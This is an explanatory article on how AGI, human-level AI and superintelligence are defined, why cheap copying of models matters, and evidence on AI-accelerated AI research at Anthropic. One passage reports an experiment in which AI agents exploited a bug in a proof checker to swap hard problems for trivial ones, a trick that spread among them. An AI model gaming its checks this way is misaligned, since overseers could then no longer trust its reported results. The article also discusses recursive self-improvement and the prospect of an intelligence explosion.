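# AGI and superintelligence, and how human-level AI differs from a human

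## What AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all of them. Researchers and AI companies often treat the two as successive stages, with "human-level AI" as a loose synonym for AGI. They disagree on where either stage begins, partly because "a human" is one person, while many copies of a computer program can run at once.

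The usual definitions of AGI more or less settle whether a single program counts as "human-level", but most leave open whether many copies of it running at once do. For example, an AI might be exactly as able as one good analyst at an investment bank, going through company accounts, building a forecast and writing it up at the same pace as its human colleagues, with about as many mistakes. If the bank ran ten thousand copies, it would get ten thousand forecasts in the time one analyst needs for one, even though no copy would be cleverer than the original.

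### Weights, copies and context windows

Copying an AI model is cheap because the model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Setting those numbers, which is called training, is slow and expensive. A computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are right more often when checked against a huge body of text and other data. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model.

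Running the trained model is called inference. Each request sends data through the weights and produces an output piece by piece. A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own task and working material. The bank can run ten thousand copies without training the model again, as long as it has enough hardware for inference. It doesn't need ten thousand files, because one set of weights on one machine can serve many tasks at the same time.

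Two copies of a model have identical weights but differ in what their context windows hold. The context window is the text and other data a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the documents for the job and whatever it has written so far. For example, one copy may have a shipping company's accounts in its window while another has a bakery chain's. When the job ends and the window empties, the weights are unchanged. A human analyst, by contrast, gets better over a year in the job. In AI, lasting improvement from experience after training is called continual learning, and inference alone does not provide it.

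A copy of an AI system can include its memory state as well as its weights. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that a computer can copy its memory state as perfectly as its programs, so a new instance can start with everything the old one had accumulated. A bank cannot duplicate an analyst along with everything she knows about a case. Operators can also halt an AI instance and resume it later.

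### Definitions of superintelligence

The statistician Irving John Good defined superintelligence decades before anyone used the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he called it an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

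A program could start the same process without meeting the full definition. It could be far better than people at designing AI but hopeless at poetry. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI risk, calls a program skilled enough at AI programming to do this a "seed AI", and adds that it might not have to qualify as AGI.

Good's definition concerns a single machine, but his earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), considers several. He wrote that it would be economical for the machines to communicate and act as one, and that they would have an advantage over human committees, which depend on speech, which is slow. He thought that if the machines communicated closely enough, whether there was one or several would be "a matter of definition". The bank's ten thousand copies could be such a case if they passed results to one another all day.

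The philosopher Nick Bostrom at first drew this line more strictly. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It could run on any hardware, including an ensemble of networked computers, but he ruled out companies and the scientific community. He conceded that they can perform tasks no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, he said, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

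This doesn't obviously exclude the ten thousand copies. Any one of them can hold the conversation with the others' notes in its context window. The remaining objection is that a group is not "an intellect", and for closely linked copies that is again Good's matter of definition.

By the time of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had made room for groups. The general definition, as AISafety.info quotes it, is an intellect whose cognitive performance goes far beyond that of people "in virtually all domains of interest". He then distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of a reading group on the book, summarise:

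- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. More members or better organisation will improve it, and it suits work that splits into parts.
- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people do things that other animals cannot.

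The forms of superintelligence differ in what they are immediately good for. In an example from the reading group's notes, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner. Bostrom thinks any of the forms could eventually lead to the others, so in the long run they could all achieve the same things.

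Ten thousand copies of a financial analyst would probably not qualify as a collective superintelligence. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's condition that the system's overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Financial analysis is only one domain, and "any current cognitive system" presumably includes large firms and research fields as well as individuals, which makes the condition much harder to meet than outperforming one person.

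### Definitions of AGI

The term AGI has had two meanings from early on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book describes a system that solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learns to solve new ones. Gubrud's definition requires human-level ability, whereas Goertzel's requires breadth, so a system that is not very intelligent could in principle satisfy it.

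Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, citing the breadth of the language models of the day, which could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

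OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), paraphrased this as making machines smarter than people, but a system can also outperform a worker by being cheaper or working without rest. The charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform, or whether many copies of a system may be counted together. OpenAI did not clarify this later; Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it. A few months afterwards, the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

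The most careful attempt to pull level and breadth apart came from Google DeepMind. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, arranged AI systems in a grid. One side of the grid is generality, either narrow or general. The other is performance, which rises in steps from Emerging to Superhuman. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, restate the thresholds for general systems:

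- Competent: the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks
- Expert: the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than all humans

In the grid's narrow category, the chess computer Deep Blue is rated Virtuoso, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated Superhuman. In the general category, Superhuman means superintelligence, and the systems of 2023 reached only Emerging.

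Comparing a system with skilled adults sets a higher bar than it may seem. In valuing companies, for example, the system is compared with analysts rather than with adults in general, most of whom cannot do it. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, instead use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so "better than the median" is an easier test in their scheme for tasks that require professional training. Both schemes compare a system with individuals, so one that outperforms 100% of humans may still do worse than a well-run laboratory. Genewein and colleagues therefore set a higher bar for superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of experts, while keeping AGI at roughly the level of the median person.

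Breadth is the weaker of the grid's two axes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that it has only two values, "narrow" and "general". They propose five degrees of generality instead. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass to be general. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are considered generally intelligent even though each person is better at some tasks than others.

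The physicist Anthony Aguirre starts from that unevenness. People differ so much at any given kind of mental work, he argues in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that there is no "human level" to reach, and an AI will in any case be far above people in some abilities while below them in others. He grades general-purpose AI instead:

- Human-competitive AI, or weak AGI, performs tasks at about the average human level.
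- Expert-competitive AI, or partial AGI, performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with limited autonomy.
- Full AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, on its own, and learns new skills efficiently.
- Superintelligence far surpasses human capabilities in every domain and outperforms the collective expertise of humanity.

Aguirre writes of full AGI that "No human has this type of intelligence". He suggests imagining the ten most knowledgeable and competent people you know of combined into one person, who also speaks a hundred languages and never tires. This is very different from the analyst. His definition also conflicts with the grid, because he counts a system slightly better than the best human expert at every task as full AGI, while Morris and colleagues already count it as superintelligence.

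### One system under five definitions

Suppose the bank's program has the same middling competence in law, programming, marketing and most other desk work. Each copy performs like the median skilled professional, far below the top experts, and retains nothing once a job is over. Whether this program counts as AGI depends on the definition. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AGI should match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts. Their tests cover long-term memory storage, which this program lacks.

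| Definition of AGI | Threshold | Does the program count? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Median of skilled adults on most tasks | Yes, probably |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's range of abilities, memory included | No, it stores nothing |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | No, it only matches them |
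| Aguirre, full AGI | Top expert level at essentially everything | No |

Two of these verdicts are open to dispute. Morris and colleagues regard the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, so the program might also fail their test if it is applied strictly. Under the charter, the answer changes from "no" to something like "yes" if outperforming people includes doing the same work in greater volume or at a lower price.

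In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a similar exercise on the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, psychological testing or how efficiently a system acquires new skills did not support it, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on whether the systems were replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, and the systems have improved a lot since then. But better systems don't by themselves remove the disagreement, because the definitions measure different quantities. The choice of definition would matter until a system met all of them.

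### Ability, breadth and numbers

The term "human-level" conflates how capable one copy of an AI is, how broad its abilities are, and what all its copies can do together. The last rarely comes up for people, because a person has no copies, so definitions that use a person as the standard didn't need to include it.

A single chart can show both a system's ability and its breadth. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and recording the percentage of a human sample that it beats on each. The resulting profile is likely to be jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. AISafety.info concludes that by the time an AI is at least human-level at everything, it will probably be vastly superhuman at some important things. The idea of an AI exactly as able as one analyst, with no strengths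 or weaknesses of its own, is therefore a convenient simplification.

The number of copies is harder to separate from intelligence, even in testing. Modern systems come with tools and can sometimes call on other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because the bare model is becoming difficult to isolate and its results are less and less informative about real use. They admit that this has an awkward result, since a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If the bank's program can start 9,999 copies of itself whenever it gets a hard question, a test of the whole system measures the collective. The score may drop if that ability is switched off, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

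The term "human-level AI" is clearer if it means that a single copy of the AI performs about as well as one person, regardless of what many copies can do together. The bank then has human-level AI in both cases, at least for financial analysis. The definition doesn't cover how much more the bank can do with ten thousand copies than with one, which depends on its hardware, how well the copies work together and whether the job can be split.

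## The view that AGI and superintelligence are two separate stages

If AGI means matching one ordinary person and superintelligence means outdoing a whole field of research, a lot of progress has to happen between them. This is the basic reason for treating them as separate stages. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue for this distinction in detail in their report on how AI might get from one stage to the other and what could stop it.

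### Two thresholds, far apart

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI, even by their median-person standard, to be superhuman at many tasks already, because today's models are.

Their threshold for superintelligence is much higher. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. A group that size is comparable to a specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must do this on virtually every kind of task that people care about, and it should also be faster than the experts, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

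The comparison is with experts using 2010 technology because human ability grows as tools and textbooks improve. In the extreme case, people could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then using it, which experts limited to 2010 technology couldn't do.

Comparing a system with groups of people avoids an argument about what counts as one system. A superintelligence may well consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing it with a single person would require deciding whether those copies count as one system or millions. Genewein and colleagues instead compare the whole system with the best that people could achieve in any arrangement, such as a lone genius or a team of the ideal size.

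A system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would fall between these two thresholds. Its range would exceed any individual's, since no person is an expert in surgery, contract law, chip design and everything else. Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it below their upper threshold because it would not outperform a large organisation of such experts. On Aguirre's scale, roughly the same system is full AGI.

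They also considered a stricter test, under which superintelligence begins when a large group of people can no longer improve the system's results by helping it. They rejected it partly because people who use AI may keep getting more capable for a long time, which could push the threshold very high.

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of thresholds. Any scheme that defines AGI by the median person and superintelligence by a whole research field will leave a large gap between them. The gap would be much smaller if superintelligence only had to beat the best individuals, as it does for Morris and colleagues. The two are separate stages in practice only if moving from one to the other also takes time or needs something that AGI doesn't already provide.

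### Intelligence as a continuum

Genewein and colleagues don't try to define either threshold exactly. They justify this with a mathematical measure of intelligence that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, meaning a world that responds to the agent's actions, plus a rule for assigning rewards. One example is chess against a fixed opponent, with a reward for winning. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

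K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives about one in a million. An agent gets a high score by doing well in a wide range of environments, so a program that only plays chess scores badly however well it plays.

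Scores on this measure are continuous, and no single score marks where AGI becomes superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues conclude that they don't need an exact threshold as long as the two are far apart. Similarly, a village is clearly different from a capital city, even though no single extra house turns one into the other.

But a continuum also weakens the idea of stages. If nothing special happens at either threshold, a steadily improving system will pass both without any visible break. Two systems with very different strengths can also have the same score, so a single score could not show whether a system is at human level in every area.

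Nobody can calculate the score. Doing so would require finding the shortest program for each environment, which means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which by definition has the highest possible score, is also uncomputable. Programs can approximate it, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the measure literally. It helps explain what "more intelligent" could mean for very different systems, but it is not evidence about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

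### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI could advance from AGI to superintelligence. Several could operate at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

The most familiar pathway is **scaling**, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. It is the only pathway with a track record to extrapolate from. More computing power would in theory let a system search more hypotheses and plans, and so get better at everything, but in practice brute-force search fails almost everywhere. Even in chess, the strongest engines look at a tiny part of the possible games and depend on good rules about where to look. These rules make a system efficient, but they also build in assumptions that more hardware cannot remove.

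**New paradigms** might remove them. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's method of training a large model and then freezing its weights will not even reach AGI. Researchers are trying to add continual learning, better working memory and more robust decision-making, which count as evolutions of the current approach. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new architecture, or hardware that computes with spikes as neurons do. Almost nobody can forecast when one will come or what it will do.

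The third pathway is **collectives**. Many AGI systems could, for instance, form a fully automated company and solve problems that none of them could solve alone. An AI chief executive might talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. It is still unclear how much copies of the same model gain from working together.

The last is **recursive improvement**, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Genewein and colleagues describe three versions. In the first, AI can improve the code and chip designs of its successors. In the second, it can produce data, such as proofs, software tools and worked solutions, that makes later systems more capable. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess and Go by training on the results of its own search, while its design stayed the same. The third is division of labour, where specialisation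 frees resources that the group then reinvests. They give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even with access to every earlier physics book.

### What could get in the way

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks and treat the seriousness of each as an open question:

- High-quality text for training may run out later this decade.
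- Investment, chips and energy may not grow fast enough.
- Large pretrained neural networks may be the wrong basis for AGI, even with all the later additions.
- Research may get harder as a field matures and the easy discoveries run out.
- AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones, a hypothesis they call the "abstraction barrier".
- Developers may lack ways to evaluate general ability above the human level.
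- Governments or companies may slow AI down on purpose, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash.

They think it may matter fairly little that research gets harder if AI can do the research. Economists have estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years, but a company could start about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

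The abstraction barrier is harder to assess. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model would arrive at general relativity. They are relying on intuition, because too little text of that kind was ever written to run the experiment. AI systems have proved new theorems, but Genewein and colleagues regard most such achievements as exploration within concepts that people supplied. If the barrier is real, a single copy of an AI might stay near human level, but a collective could still far exceed that level.

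The evaluation problem already shows up in experiments. Genewein and colleagues describe one in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats. If improvement depends on automatic scoring like this, a system's scores can keep rising without any improvement in its mathematics.

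Genewein and colleagues distinguish clearly between AGI and superintelligence but, despite this long list of bottlenecks, do not expect AI to stay at human level for long. That would require several of the bottlenecks to block progress completely just as AI reached human level. With low confidence, they think it more likely that AI either levels off before AGI or goes from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence "relatively smoothly".

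### The same AI in larger numbers

One of their own examples makes the gap look even narrower. They ask the reader to imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. They write that it seems hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to superintelligence, even though each system on its own might still be at human level.

If they are right, the step from AGI to superintelligence depends on how much hardware is available and how cheaply it runs the program, and doesn't require a more intelligent program. There would still be a gap between the two if the first AGI were so expensive that its owner could run only a few copies. Genewein and colleagues think that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers would be affordable "if not initially, then after a few years".

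Genewein and colleagues qualify this point, since the advantage of numbers depends on how many problems a group can usefully divide up. They conclude only that large enough groups would probably be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense". A defender of two stages can reasonably reply that some problems need a better idea rather than more people. But then the gap between the stages depends on the task, whereas Genewein and colleagues started with a general threshold.

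### How long the gap would last if AI did the research

The copies could also close the gap by doing AI research. Genewein and colleagues think this could produce anything from explosive growth in capability to a feedback loop that soon stalls. The outcome depends largely on how quickly research gets harder, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. Each time it makes the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doubled workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time the last one took. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes nine, the third takes just under seven, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. This is called hyperbolic growth, and in reality some limit would end it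 long before efficiency became infinite. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows down.

Several economists and forecasters study this feedback with fuller models. Eth and Davidson asked in 2025 whether automated AI research would cause an intelligence explosion through software alone. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek used a growth model in 2026 to study when automating AI research would be explosive. In some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate would happen within months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

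The calculation leaves out experiments, though. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time, and copying a researcher does not add chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard formula from economics in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. The pace of research is then proportional to the square root of each, so doubling the number of researchers without adding chips makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. With this change, the second doubling in the example takes nearly thirteen months instead of nine. Progress then gradually slows instead of exploding, even though research gets harder at the same rate as before.

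Whitfill and Wu examined in a 2025 paper whether compute bottlenecks of this sort would prevent an intelligence explosion. The answer depends largely on how much compute the experiments need. If better software reduces that amount as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, the limit disappears and an explosion is possible again. If researchers can only learn what they need from ever larger training runs, the limit remains. Genewein and colleagues expect experiments to grow, and add that even very fast researchers would have to wait for factories to make better chips.

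### Measurements at Anthropic

Weaker forms of this loop already exist, because AI companies use their own models for research. Much of the public evidence about its speed comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

In September 2026 the effect still looked moderate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic also reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that outside tests gave consistent results. METR (2026) ran one of these tests to find out whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a version of a contest to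 train a small language model as fast as possible.

A day later METR (2026) wrote that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. An earlier model in the series, Claude Mythos 5, had shown weak judgement. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it solved some software problems that no public model METR had tried could solve, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

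A newer and much more thorough investigation found a faster pace. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until the end of October, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

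The main measure was an index combining results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

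The September and November findings differ less than they seem to. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version of that document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that once unreleased models are included, the trend no longer looks like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, though the public models alone could be read that way.

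Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", meaning that the pace has roughly doubled and AI is the plausible cause. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

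Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to Cotra, the redacted evidence includes the reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the continuing acceleration. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the unredacted version.

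### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by a factor of far more than two. She starts from effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add, so if hardware keeps growing as before, software has to supply all of the extra growth. Software would have to improve three times as fast as before if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if hardware used to contribute half as much as software. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.

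She then applies the square-root formula. If experiments have no more chips than before, research labour must increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Since ideas also get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, she estimates that the figure today is perhaps 10 times. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

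Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of 10, but this is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave the company's staff survey little weight because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and how hard people find it to judge such things accurately. The estimate of 10 also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

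Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For the two-stage view, this would mean that the research loop had sped up before anyone built AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, and that superintelligence might follow soon after AGI. If the pace of research doubled and stayed there, ten years of work would still take five. A much shorter gap requires the pace to keep rising, which takes ever more research labour and enough chips to test what it produces. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

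Later measurements may not settle the matter quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

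## The view that human-level AI would exceed humans from the start

Another line of argument doesn't depend on AI doing AI research. An AI that only matched a person would already be able to do things no person can, and it would have these abilities on its first day of work. The argument has five premises:

1. An operator can copy a mind that is software exactly, including everything it has learned.
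2. The copies can run at the same time, each on a different task.
3. More or better hardware can make each copy think faster, or consider more at once.
4. An operator can pause a copy, save it and restore it later in the same condition.
5. Nobody can do any of this with a person.

An AI system whose individual copies only match a person therefore has abilities that no person has, even before the quality of its thinking improves.

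Current AI models already satisfy the first, second and fourth premises. The third holds only up to a point, because some thinking has to be done in sequence. The conclusion is also modest, since it leaves open how large the extra powers are. Someone with very little hardware might be able to run only two copies, which would be about as useful as two people who never sleep.

### Sotala's and Bostrom's lists

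Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys what a mind on a computer could do that a person can't. It covers both AGI and uploads, which are hypothetical human minds moved into software. Sotala distinguishes intelligence from "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its resources and allies. The argument that human-level AI would exceed humans from the start is about optimization power, which a mind can gain by being copied, without becoming more intelligent.

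His first group of advantages comes from hardware. A mind that ran 10% faster than a person would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year. But extra processors don't always bring extra speed. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from using n processors instead of one as

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

where f is the share of the work that the processors can divide among themselves. If 90% of a job divides and the other 10% has to happen in sequence, a thousand processors finish it only about ten times as fast. They might still let the mind take more into account in the same time, a bit like having a larger working memory.

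The second group of advantages comes from self-improvement. A digital mind could rewrite its own methods, remove its capacity for boredom, or design new mental modules, such as one for perceiving the structure of computer code as directly as people perceive colour. Better methods can matter more than better hardware. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Algorithms contributed a factor of roughly 43,000 and hardware a factor of about 1,000.

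The third group of advantages involves co-operation. Digital minds could copy themselves, work towards a common goal without free-riding, communicate faster, and share skills they have already learned. Sotala also lists human handicaps that digital minds might lack, such as a tendency to hold beliefs because they are socially useful.

Not all of these advantages would be available from the start. Sotala notes that nearly all of them, apart from hardware and copying, depend on the mind being easy enough to modify. Copying requires only enough hardware, since anyone can copy a file without understanding what is in it. A human-level AI could therefore copy itself at once, but might not be able to redesign itself until much later.

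AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of ten advantages from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The five hardware advantages are faster components, faster internal communication, more components, more storage, and greater reliability, which Bostrom groups with longer life and extra sensors. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor completes about two billion cycles. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and light at 300 million. If any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange signals within ten milliseconds, the brain can't be more than about 60 centimetres across, but under the same limit a computer could be the size of a dwarf planet.

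His five software advantages are close to Sotala's: editing, copying, shared goals, shared memories, and new modules and algorithms. A billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases every hour, so that each had the information all the others had learned in that hour. This would work only if the copies stored knowledge in the same format.

Bostrom's hardware figures compare parts rather than whole minds, though. A computer may need an enormous number of steps for one thought, so a human-level AI wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, and the first one might be slower. The argument is therefore safer if it relies on the ability to copy an AI rather than on its speed.

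### Six advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues restrict their own list to advantages that increase as computers improve. The table gives all six, with examples from the bank that uses AI analysts.

| Advantage | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | AI can take in and produce data ever faster. Today's language models can read several books in seconds. | The program reads ten years of a company's annual reports before a human analyst has finished the first page. |
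| Internal processing speed | More computing power lets an AI take the steps of its reasoning faster, or take more of them in parallel. | The program tests fifty sets of assumptions about oil prices side by side. |
| Working memory and memorisation | An AI can hold far more in mind than a person. Today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet. | The program compares a clause on page 12 of a contract with one on page 900 without looking either up. |
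| Substrate independence | An AI can move to another computer, possibly while it is running, or spread across several. | The bank moves its analysts to a cheaper data centre over the weekend. |
| Lossless replication | An operator can copy both the program and its memory, and so back it up, restore it or start more of it. | A faulty update ruins the program's forecasts, and the bank restores Friday's version. |
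| Sharing of experience | Copies can store and replay what others saw and did. Identical copies can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their weights. | One copy misjudges a takeover, and the bank uses the record to train all the others. |

The last advantage may be limited. Genewein and colleagues warn that records of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make such decisions oneself, because they can leave out what caused what. A copy might see from the records that another copy sold shares before the price fell, but be unable to tell whether this was skill or luck.

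Genewein and colleagues expect the gap between people and AI to widen as computing power grows. Faster computers help people too, but people still have to read the results at human speed. They also mention disadvantages of digital AI. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. Physical processes also take time, so a drug trial that follows patients for a year takes a year however fast the researchers think.

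### How replication works

Suppose the bank wants a thousand specialists in shipping companies. It trains one on old cases, and perhaps many simulated ones, then copies it, so it pays for the training only once. If the training costs $10 million, that comes to $10,000 per specialist.

The bank then saves the specialist's weights. If the specialist is in the middle of a job, the bank also saves its working state, including the context window and any notes or files. A second machine that loads both can continue the job from the same point, even mid-sentence. To start a thousand specialists, the bank loads only the weights onto enough hardware and gives each copy its own company to value.

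The bank can also branch a copy partway through a job. Suppose one specialist has spent the morning reading about a shipping line that is close to bankruptcy, and has found three ways to rescue it. The bank saves the specialist's state and starts three copies from it, one for each plan. All three have read the same documents, but none knows what progress the others are making. When they finish, the bank compares the results and continues with the best. A person can work through three plans too, but by the third she is tired and still thinking about the first two.

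The bank can fully undo a branch only while the branch's plan stays inside the computer. If the branch emails the client, the bank can't unsend the email by restoring an earlier version of the program.

When the work is done, the bank saves anything worth keeping and stops the copies, freeing the hardware for other work. It can start them again whenever another shipping line gets into trouble. Sotala describes a stranger use of the same ability, taken from earlier work by Carl Shulman. The owner of an upload could save it while it was rested and motivated, delete it when it grew tired, and restart the saved version.

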